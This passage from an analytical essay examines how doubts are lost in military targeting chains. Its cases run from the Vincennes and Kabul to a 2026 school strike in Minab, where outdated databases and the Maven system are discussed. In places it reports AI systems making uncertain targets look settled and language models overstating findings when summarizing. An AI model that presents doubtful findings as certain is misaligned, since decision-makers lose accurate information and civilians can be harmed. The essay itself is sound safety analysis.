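The researchers built a display to make such errors easier to see. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a side view replayed its path. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current identification, what was still unknown, and what a person had to assume to accept it. The designers left the decision to the officers, but the panel gave them a way to see reasons for doubt without anyone having to interrupt the captain.

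Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the display. Each ran two scenarios with it and two without, for sixteen runs of each kind. Morrison and colleagues report that with the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early on, took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats, and sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. The summary of results does not include the sizes of these differences. The trial tested all the panels together, so we can't tell from it whether the list of contrary evidence helped.

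A drop in clarifying messages is good if the display already shows the answer. But when someone asks a question aloud, the rest of the team also learns that something is in doubt, and a quieter team may miss that. None of the three measures counts mistaken attacks on airliners.

The program also measured how team members treated one another. Johnston, Paris and Smith (1999), in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, list four groups of behavior that trained observers scored. Each has a counterpart in the events of 1988:

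| Behavior | What good teams do | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Pass on what others need before they ask | Rogers did not receive the rising altitude during the final approach. |
| Communication | Make complete, clear reports | An operator reported a descent without giving the aircraft's number. |
| Supporting behavior | Correct errors, and offer and ask for help | The senior air-warfare officer relayed the descent without checking it. |
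| Initiative and leadership | State priorities and guide others | The coordinator took over from an officer who seemed weak. |

The training took about five and a half hours. Students worked through decision problems on a computer, learned to recognize the four behaviors, and then practiced as a team. After each practice run, an instructor helped them find good and bad examples of the behaviors in their own performance, and by the second run the student playing the captain led the discussion. These discussions give junior members a regular chance to point out the captain's mistakes while nothing is at stake.

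For a final experiment, Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. Five other teams had used the display alone. The researchers describe what they expected but give no results, and they report that getting observers to agree on scores had been a major difficulty. In another of the program's experiments, training teams to adapt their coordination under pressure improved their performance, but the researchers found no conclusive effect of the stress level itself. Although the program was about stress, no simulator can make people fear for their lives.

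### Crew resource management in aviation

Airlines had begun working on the same problem a decade earlier. In 1977 a KLM captain started a takeoff in fog at Tenerife while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am jet was clear of the runway, the captain said it was, and the two planes collided, killing 583 people. The following year, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, after circling while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made the captain understand how little was left.

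In both cockpits, the captain's rank made it hard for others to object or to be taken seriously. Crew resource management trains crews to use everyone's knowledge despite differences in rank. It teaches captains to invite corrections and junior crew members to keep raising them. In one common sequence, a crew member first asks a question ("Have you seen our fuel?"), then states the danger, then says plainly that the captain must change course, and finally takes over if the captain still does not respond. This gives junior pilots a ready way to contradict the captain in an emergency.

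Airlines also gave the second pilot a clearer job. Many now call this person the "pilot monitoring" instead of the "pilot not flying," and the job includes watching the flight path and speaking up when something departs from the plan.

In a 1994 study of 37 major accidents in which crew errors played a part, the National Transportation Safety Board found failures to monitor or challenge in 31. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. This fits the idea that it is harder to correct a superior than a subordinate. But captains may also take the controls when a flight becomes difficult, which would raise their share of accidents even if first officers challenged them freely.

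Crew resource management training changes behavior. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations and found that people generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators or on flights. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor et al., 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. It is much harder to show that the training prevents accidents, because accidents are rare and airlines were improving aircraft and procedures at the same time.

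A targeting staff can borrow these methods of challenge and backup, but its members work in different conditions. Two pilots sit side by side, see many of the same instruments, and could both die if an error goes unchallenged. An imagery analyst may never meet the approver and may not learn that a strike took place.

Crews also need practice to stay good at backing each other up. On December 22, 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg, which also carried Aegis, fired at two US Navy jets in the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. It destroyed one, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Sailors targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists "lack of forceful backup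 on the cruiser" among the causes, using the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is about to make a mistake.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly. The sailors on watch did not know it was down, so even a confident sailor could not have raised the fault as an objection. Other sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group. Investigators found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the team was unable to help.

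### Whose advice the leader uses

A challenge changes the decision only if the leader gives it some weight. Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995), in *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making*, set out a theory of teams in which a leader decides after hearing from specialists. It explains the accuracy of such a team mainly by three things:

- Team informity is how much of the relevant information the members have.
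- Staff validity is how well the members' recommendations predict the right decision.
- Hierarchical sensitivity is how well the leader weights each member's recommendation.

In *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making*, Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1998) tested the theory on 95 four-person teams doing a simulated naval task. The theory's variables accounted for more than half of the differences in accuracy. In a later experiment with 105 teams, the theory predicted how closely a team's decisions followed the right answers from case to case, but it predicted other parts of accuracy less well, such as whether a team was too aggressive on average.

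The leader's weights can be worked out from past decisions. Suppose a leader rates buildings from 0 to 10 on how strongly the evidence suggests that they hold ammunition, after hearing ratings from software and two analysts:

| Software | Imagery analyst | Signals analyst | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |

When the software's rating rises by five points, the leader's rises by 3.5, so the software's weight is 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.7. The same calculation gives the imagery analyst 0.2 and the signals analyst 0.1:

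leader's rating = 0.7 × software + 0.2 × imagery + 0.1 × signals

If the software rates the next building at 9 and both analysts rate it at 2, the leader arrives at 6.9. Under a rule that everything above 6 goes forward, the building goes forward over both analysts' objections, though the leader may sincerely believe that everyone had a say. With equal weights, the rating would be 4.3 and the building would not go forward.

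Whether 0.7 is too much depends on how good the advice is. Suppose the software and the imagery analyst are typically off by two points and the signals analyst by one, with independent errors that average out to zero. Measured as a standard deviation, the leader's typical error is then:

√(0.7² × 2² + 0.2² × 2² + 0.1² × 1²) ≈ 1.5 points

This team gives its leader good advice, but the leader weights it badly. Equal weights would reduce the error to 1.0, as would relying on the signals analyst alone. The best weights, about 0.67 for the signals analyst and 0.17 for each of the others, would reduce it to 0.8.

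Real leaders are less consistent, so a staff would have to estimate the weights statistically from many cases. This would not work if the analysts always copied the software's rating, because the staff could not separate the analysts' influence from the software's.

*A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams* keeps the leader's weighting but replaces the other two variables with one, the overall quality of the members' advice, and tests this version on simulated teams. For a targeting chain, it still seems worth measuring separately how informed the members are, because a staff can then tell whether to fix poor advice by finding more evidence or by training the adviser.

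On the Vincennes, Rogers gave great weight to the senior air-warfare officer, who was fully qualified and had served five years aboard. That was sensible given the officer's past performance, but in the last minute the advice was only as reliable as the shouted reports it was based on. A commander who learned to trust an analyst years ago could make the same mistake if the analyst now mostly passes on what software produces. The theory also assumes that advice flows up to the leader, so it barely accounts for advisers who change each other's minds before the advice gets there.

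### The Kabul strike and the proposed dissenter

On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a U.S. drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Zemari Ahmadi, the driver of the targeted car, worked for an aid organization. Commanders believed the car was about to be used in an attack by the Islamic State's Afghan branch. According to U.S. Central Command, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell (the team running the operation) had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about threats in the 36 hours before the strike.

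Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him blaming "an aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. The team had followed Ahmadi's Toyota Corolla for eight hours. CBS News reported that they saw ordinary activity during that time as hostile because of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs.

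For example, suppose the odds that a driver is an attacker start at 1 to 20, and the team watches the driver do five things, such as loading containers into a car, that an aid worker would be just as likely to do. The odds should stay at 1 to 20. If the team treats each action as twice as likely to come from an attacker, the odds double five times, to 32 to 20, and the team becomes 62 percent sure without having learned anything. Eight hours of watching then makes the mistake worse, because the team misjudges more actions in the same way.

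Said proposed putting someone in the strike cell to question its interpretations, a role the military calls a red team. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he describes this person pointing out that an activity could be sinister "but it could also be very benign." The dissenter would, in effect, keep asking how often an innocent driver would do the same thing. Because disagreeing would be part of the job, it would take less courage than a sailor needs to jump up in front of the captain.

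On the Vincennes, the officer who suspected an airliner spoke up and had no effect, so a dissenter would need more than the chance to speak. A useful dissenter would have direct access to the video and reports, a right to an answer, and the power to delay a strike while someone checks, at least when waiting would not endanger others. This could have mattered in Kabul, where evidence of a child was visible two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said acknowledged that his team had weeks to study the data while the strike cell had hours, so a dissenter watching live might not have seen it.

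Teams may also learn to discount a person whose job is to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that someone who really disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate. A force could therefore choose dissenters who have studied the evidence separately and let them agree when convinced. In *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*, the Center for Civilians in Conflict asked for broader changes to American targeting policy, including a higher priority for protecting civilians.

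### When the colleague is software

An analyst who doubts a colleague's label can ask what the colleague saw, and the colleague can look again and perhaps change their mind. If software produced the label, the analyst can usually correct it or add a note, but then has to persuade the next person in the chain, who may trust the software over the analyst.

It may be easier to contradict software than a captain, since software has no rank and can't be offended. But an analyst who overrules a system with a good record may have to justify that to a superior, and will look foolish if the system was right. Experiments on automated advice don't settle which effect is stronger, because they measure whether someone accepts a recommendation, not whether that person will tell a commander it is wrong.

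Software could also challenge and back up the team in some ways. It could flag a report that contradicts the label, or detect that nobody has opened that report, and it would issue these warnings regardless of rank. But like the TADMUS panel, it can bring up only evidence it has, and a busy officer can dismiss a message on a screen even more easily than Rogers dismissed a raised voice. It is also unlikely to detect that a coordinator is tired and shouting unless someone has designed it to.

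Communicating by computer changes how teams work even when every member is human. Hedlund's *Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Communication in Hierarchical Team Decision Making* found that teams in the same room communicated more often about information, procedures and decisions. In a later experiment, Hedlund, Ilgen and Hollenbeck (1998) found that face-to-face team members were better informed and gave better advice, while leaders who communicated by computer were better at telling good advisers from poor ones. A shared targeting screen may have both effects, giving the approver a clearer record of who was right but reducing the casual talk in which people mention doubts.

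Replacing junior analysts with software removes both their errors and the challenges they raise. In 1988, a junior coordinator on the USS Vincennes wrongly reported that an aircraft was descending, while operators on the USS Sides correctly recognized it as a civilian flight. With smaller staffs, fewer people could have spread the false report or recognized the civilian flight. Fewer people would also gain the experience that lets senior officers recognize a bad report.

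The Navy trials and the studies of hierarchical teams compared displays, training and ways of communicating in all-human teams, so they do not directly test either change. A direct test would plant the same wrong identification in many exercises and randomly vary whether it came from a person or from software, and whether the team kept its junior analysts. Observers would record whether anyone objected, how soon and with what evidence, and whether the leader stopped to check.

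## How doubts are lost between one step and the next

A doubt can be lost from a targeting chain without anyone suppressing it, because an analyst may write it down but the next person receives only the conclusion. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The recipient can no longer check the inference against the evidence and has to rely on their trust in the sender.

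Every large organization depends on summaries, because an approver with fifty targets to decide on can't study fifty folders. Summarizing becomes dangerous when the conclusion looks more certain at each step, because the person with the most power to act on it then has less reason to question it than anyone earlier in the chain.

### How "probably" turns into "yes"

In the warehouse example, the finding could change like this:

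| Where it appears | What it says |
|---|---|
| Analyst's note | Probably an ammunition store. Army trucks outside on three days in March. A grain merchant may have taken over the lease. |
| Target folder | Function: ammunition storage |
| Vetting record | Three agencies concur, one does not |
| Approver's list | Ammunition store, vetted |

The folder has a field for what the building is used for but none for how sure the analyst is, and "vetted" is accurate because the agencies did vote. So the approver doesn't know about the merchant or the dissenting vote, even though nobody has lied.

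A yes-or-no field loses the most information about doubt, since 55 percent and 99 percent both become "yes." Words keep more of it, but people read them differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, describes a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility." When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. American intelligence agencies now use a standard scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" 80 to 95 percent. The scale can help an approver only if the list includes the word the analyst used in the original note.

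Dates get lost too. "This building is a naval facility" may have been certain when someone entered it, but if the record shows no date, it looks the same seven years later. Suppose 1 percent of the buildings on a target list change use each year. After seven years, 0.99⁷, or 93 percent, are still in their old use, so about 68 records in 1,000 are wrong. At 3 percent a year, about 190 are. These rates are invented, and few of the changes would turn a barracks into a school.

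A doubt can also be recorded in full somewhere the next person doesn't look, such as a chat log or a second database. Investigators may find it quickly afterward, which makes the failure look like carelessness, even though the person who needed it may have had no way of knowing it existed.

Software can hide doubts or preserve them. A detection model computes a confidence score for each object, and designers decide whether the operator sees the score or only a box. Language models can drop doubts when they summarize text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to turn a limited finding into a broad claim, and asking the models to be accurate made this more common. Those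 models are now well out of date, and target folders differ from scientific papers. A current model might do much better, and could list every "probably" in a long folder beside the summary, which few staff officers would have time to do by hand. A force would have to test the model on its own files before relying on it.

### Three ticks

Suppose the approver's list has three columns for the warehouse: the coordinates are right, the building holds ammunition, and no civilians are inside. Analysts are 90 percent sure of each, and the list shows three ticks. The case for the strike needs all three to be true. If the findings are independent, the chance of that is:

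0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

The approver sees three ticks but should be only 73 percent sure that all three are right. With five findings of the same quality, the figure falls to 59 percent. For the approver to be 95 percent sure of all three, the analysts would have to be more than 98 percent sure of each.

If the findings are not independent, the chance that all three are correct can lie anywhere from 70 to 90 percent. It is 70 percent if no two of the errors ever occur in the same file, because their chances then add up to 30 percent, and 90 percent if all three errors always occur together. Shared errors make a check by several reviewers less reliable, because the reviewers are all checking the same claim and can all miss the same error. These findings are separate claims that must all hold, so when errors cluster in a few files, more of the other files are entirely correct. But if all three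 findings rely on one stale record, the 90 percent estimates may be too high, because the analysts probably didn't allow for that when they made them.

Ticks also hide which finding is weakest. Findings at 99, 99 and 74 percent give almost the same joint figure, 73 percent, but a staff that could see the numbers would know to work on the third finding next. Carrying the uncertainty forward is useful mainly because it shows people where to look. Verbal labels would do this less well, since three "very likely" findings on the agencies' scale could have a joint probability anywhere from 51 to 86 percent.

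Stated confidence must also match how often the findings are right. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers of the time were overconfident, meaning that fewer than 90 percent of the labels they gave with 90 percent confidence were right. People can be overconfident too. A staff can check both people and models by counting how many past "90 percent" findings turned out to be true, as long as someone recorded the number and later learned the answer.

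### The convoy in Uruzgan

People can lose a doubt even when no AI is involved. On February 21, 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles full of civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. David Cloud's *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (2011), in the Los Angeles Times, gives the American count as 15 or 16 men killed and 12 people wounded, including a woman and three children. Elders from the victims' villages counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four.

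Major General Timothy McHale investigated for the US military, and his file, which later became public, includes a transcript of the drone crew's conversations. An American special forces team near the village of Khod was expecting an attack, and a Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Image screeners in Florida watched the drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat. The drone's crew in Nevada read the chat and radioed an air controller on the ground, who passed the reports to the ground force commander.

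The screeners first reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to call out children than rifles. The crew then told the controller that the screeners saw 21 military-aged men, no women and two possible children. When the controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew said more like teenagers. Later the crew reported that the screeners had updated their count to one adolescent. The controller promised to tell the commander, and added that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

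The report of "at least one child" became a report of one adolescent who might count as a fighter. By the crew's account, part of the change came from the screeners, who may have been trying to be more precise. But the crew questioned the report of children much harder than anything that pointed to an attack. McHale blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting for depriving the commander of vital information. When the helicopters fired, the vehicles were roughly 12 kilometers from the soldiers and heading away from them. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly colored clothing and realized women might be present.

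The working test for judgment is whether a person has their own evidence, real alternatives and an effect on the outcome. The screeners had the best evidence, but their view reached the commander only through people who disagreed with it. The commander had alternatives, because the vehicles were far away and could be watched for longer, but had little evidence about whether children were present except the last report to come through the radio chain. The crew could have passed on the screeners' exact words and then added that they disagreed. The commander would then at least have known about the disagreement and could have asked to speak to the screeners.

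### A wall and a note in Minab

On February 28, 2026, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The doubts that might have prevented the strike were lost over about ten years. Because the Pentagon has kept its investigation secret, most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the country's ideological military force. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the school had once been part of the base. By the time of the strike, a wall had separated the two for about a decade, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A teachers' union representative told the Associated Press, in an article carried by The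 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name for children whose families were close to the Guard or other state institutions. The representative added that children are civilians whatever their families do.

The American record stayed the same when the site changed. The main US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it and is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, adds that in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20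 years old.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the naval facility seemed to have become a school, and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders who later chose targets. The analyst drew the right conclusion from the evidence, but it had no effect on the strike, so by the working test the analyst's judgment was outside the chain.

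At least two intelligence databases still have no connection to the authoritative one, according to the Los Angeles Times report. Linking them would help, but it would not be enough if the note arrived as one more comment under a record still labeled "naval facility." When a note contradicts a record, the record should be marked as disputed on every list and map until someone settles the question and signs for it. This would create work, because analysts write many notes and some are wrong. A force could limit the marking to notes that suggest a protected place, such as a school, a hospital or a mosque.

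Analysts reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without updating the database, according to press reports cited in a letter from 25 U.S. Senate Democrats (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. The reports don't describe what information the reviewers had or what they were supposed to check, so it is unclear whether they had evidence of their own. A reviewer who only had to confirm that the coordinates fell on a building would have had no reason to flag a school. Unlike the 2019 note, a correction to the database would have reached the people who built the target list.

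The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to the New York Times, as cited by The Decoder. If that is right, the images dated from about the time of the analyst's note, when the wall had probably stood for several years, so they may have shown enough to raise a doubt. A fresh image would have been much better, but someone would still have had to look at it and ask what the building was for.

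### Fewer people to look for schools

In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy for reducing civilian harm that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. OPB reports that Hegseth also drastically scaled back an office that Congress had created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, shrank from ten people to one. Zhang was writing in July, so the figure doesn't show how many people were on the team in February.

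Specialists in civilian harm can help keep doubts from being lost. An analyst who builds a target folder looks for signs that a building is military, while these specialists look for people who live, study or work nearby. They would be more likely to consult a map that shows a school, which would give them evidence of their own. They could also recommend removing a target or waiting for new imagery. Whether this would have changed the outcome at Minab depends on whether commanders would have listened.

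Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the year before March 2026. That seems likely for American operations as a whole, but it isn't evidence about this one target. Even a full team of ten would have struggled with the volume, since 1,000 targets divided equally would have meant 100 each.

### Warnings that the intelligence was old

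The doubt about Minab could still have reached the people in charge. CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the mistake. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

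If this account is accurate, the commanders meet all three conditions of the test, so they did exercise judgment, though badly. They had evidence that the record might be wrong. They had alternatives, since a building doesn't move and they could have postponed the strike or ordered new imagery. Their decision also determined whether the missiles were launched.

In the commanders' defense, the warning concerned the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. It also covered more than one target, and if it appeared on a large share of the list, it did little to help them find the dangerous entries. People learn to click past a warning that is nearly always there. An automatic comparison with public maps would have complemented the warning well, because it could have narrowed a long list of old records to the few that conflicted with the maps.

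A hard stop would go further by blocking the release of a fixed target for a strike if the evidence behind it was older than a set limit. The block would stay in place until someone supplied a newer image and recorded what it showed. Satellites and analysts are scarce, so this would delay some strikes on real military sites, and a force under attack might be unable to wait. Delay is a weak objection in a war that one side has planned for weeks.

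The time limit in such a rule has to run from the date of the evidence. If it ran from the last review, the repeated reviews of the Minab site might have kept restarting it, and the record would have passed as current. Commanders would also need a way to override the stop in an emergency. An officer should have to give a reason for each target, because if one signature can override the stop for a whole list, the stop becomes another warning to bypass.

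Vetting was designed to catch this kind of error, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. The command reviewed its targets before the war, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the paper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 there was hardly anyone to fill the jobs.

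Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's outdated data, according to a preliminary finding that the New York Times reported and Futurism quotes. Anyone who later checked the coordinates against the database would have found a match.

### The morning of February 28

American and Israeli air strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, according to US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A Minab resident who had been in touch with four people with direct knowledge of the attack told Amnesty that school staff began calling parents at about 10 to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10:45.

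Crust News reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school while classes were in session. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026) shows at least eight impact sites within the naval compound and the school. This pattern fits the reported error, in which planners treated the school as another building on the base. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners load in advance, so no aircrew looked at the building as the missiles approached. In Uruzgan, by contrast, the helicopter crews saw the people they were shooting at and stopped firing.

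Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156, which Crust News breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Earlier figures were higher. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175 dead in March, and the senators repeated that number in July. Cohen reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

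### The investigation nobody can read

After a strike, the American military assesses the damage in three stages. According to Cohen's sources, staff had completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and these showed that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the mission. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third stage. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a strike this important.

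A general from outside Central Command carried out a separate investigation and interviewed people involved in the strike. Cohen's sources said Central Command "locked down" information from the interviews so that only a handful of officers could see it, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid another mistake. A US official disputed part of this, telling CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources said they could have.

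If the sources are right, the chain lost information on the way back down as well as on the way up. The *Palau*'s navigators learned from their mistakes because whoever received a bad bearing could tell the person who had taken it. An analyst who had marked the Minab record as correct might never find out why it was wrong.

People also had reason to be careful about what they put in writing. The year before, a DIA analysis had found that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to President Trump's public claims. Cohen reports that the analysis outraged the White House and Hegseth, and that the DIA's director was later fired. One source said that leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command wanted to avoid a repeat. Staff who saw this happen may hesitate to record an unwelcome doubt.

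The investigating officer submitted findings in April. A US official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which fits the story of the note and the unlinked databases. In May, Cooper said only that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike. In June, senators added a clause to the annual defense bill to withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until Congress received the unredacted investigation, according to an Associated Press report on WOKV. In their July letter, senators asked for a public version and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

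In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission, as quoted by Crust News, called the school "clearly identifiable" and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence." The State Department rejected the report as not credible. Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

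On October 15, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. It was still unpublished on October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and it appears to have remained so in the month after the elections.

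No American rule forced the military to work faster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. It would be hard to get any commander to accept a full pause in the middle of a war. A narrower rule might be easier, such as suspending strikes on other targets whose records are as old as the one that failed. In March 2026, applying that rule would have required only the finding that the record was out of date, which the military reportedly had within two weeks.

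### How much AI contributed

In the days after the strike, critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026) reported in March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign then blamed humans instead. The New York Times reported that investigators were looking at whether AI models or other software had played a part, but officials told the Times that the strike was "human error" regardless of what the investigators found. Cohen's sources stress old intelligence and haste.

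The Bloomberg reports from the autumn give AI a larger role. According to Crust News, the October 15 article said that the unpublished investigation found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. EconoTimes writes that Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Both are secondhand accounts of a document the public can't check, and neither defines "overreliance".

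The two sets of accounts are compatible, because relying too much on software is a human error. David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that a human had probably made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it doesn't establish what the human knew.

"Overreliance" could describe several failures. Maven may have taken the site from the old database and recommended it. In that case the software added little to the error, because people working by hand from the same database could have nominated the same site. Staff may also have assumed that a target on Maven's map had been checked when it had not, so that the software made a doubtful record look settled. Or Maven may have produced targets faster than people could review them. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets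 on the first day.

Maven's involvement alone can't show which of these happened. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it would have been involved in nearly every strike, good or bad. The system's logs would be much more informative, because they might show whether the screen displayed the age of the record, whether anyone opened a newer image, and how long the target was in front of a person before approval.

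The public record does establish that the error predated the software's part in the war. The wrong entry, the unlinked note and the reviews that made no correction all came from people and databases. AI could have caught the mistake, for instance by comparing the record with public maps, but either nobody had set it up to do so or the check didn't work.

Central Command has since moved in that direction. After the strike, it made dozens of changes to Maven with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff draw on more public information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

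These changes address the right problem, but no published test shows how many errors they catch. Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags another school that the database lists as a naval facility, the warning and the error will be in separate systems, as they were in 2019, until a person corrects the database.

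## Judgment exercised in advance: thresholds, categories and limits

The entry "naval facility" in the record for the Minab site was probably correct when it was made, and whoever made it was not deciding whether to bomb a school. The Arms Control Association reports a preliminary finding that the site was later put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

Software applies such early choices to more cases. People label the examples a model learns from, define its categories, set the score that counts as a match, and fix how many civilian deaths an officer may accept without asking a superior. By the working test, these people have real alternatives, and they often affect who dies more than any single approver does. But they have no evidence about the particular person or building, because no case has come up yet.

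### Moving a threshold

A threshold is the score above which a system or its users treat a case as positive. In a hypothetical example, software scores 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 belong to an armed group. With a strict threshold, it correctly flags 60 percent of the members and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of everyone else. Loosening the threshold raises those rates to 90 percent and 1 percent.

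| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 12,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 1,960 | 9,800 | 7,840 |
| Names on the list | 13,960 | 27,800 | 13,840 |
| Share of names that are right | 86% | 65% | 43% |

Other people outnumber members 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging an extra 0.8 percent of them adds more names than finding another 30 percent of the members. Most of the names added by the change are therefore wrong, although the loose list as a whole is still 65 percent right, which might reassure a commander. Loosening the threshold makes sense only to someone who thinks finding one more member is worth wrongly flagging 1.3 other people.

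No later reviewer makes that choice. A reviewer who opens one of the 7,840 files sees a name and a score, but can't tell from them that the name would have been left off last week's list. If reviewers miss 30 percent of the wrong names, 588 get through under the strict threshold and 2,940 under the loose one. To keep the number at 588 under the loose threshold, they would have to miss only 6 percent, on a list twice as long.

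### How Lavender rated people

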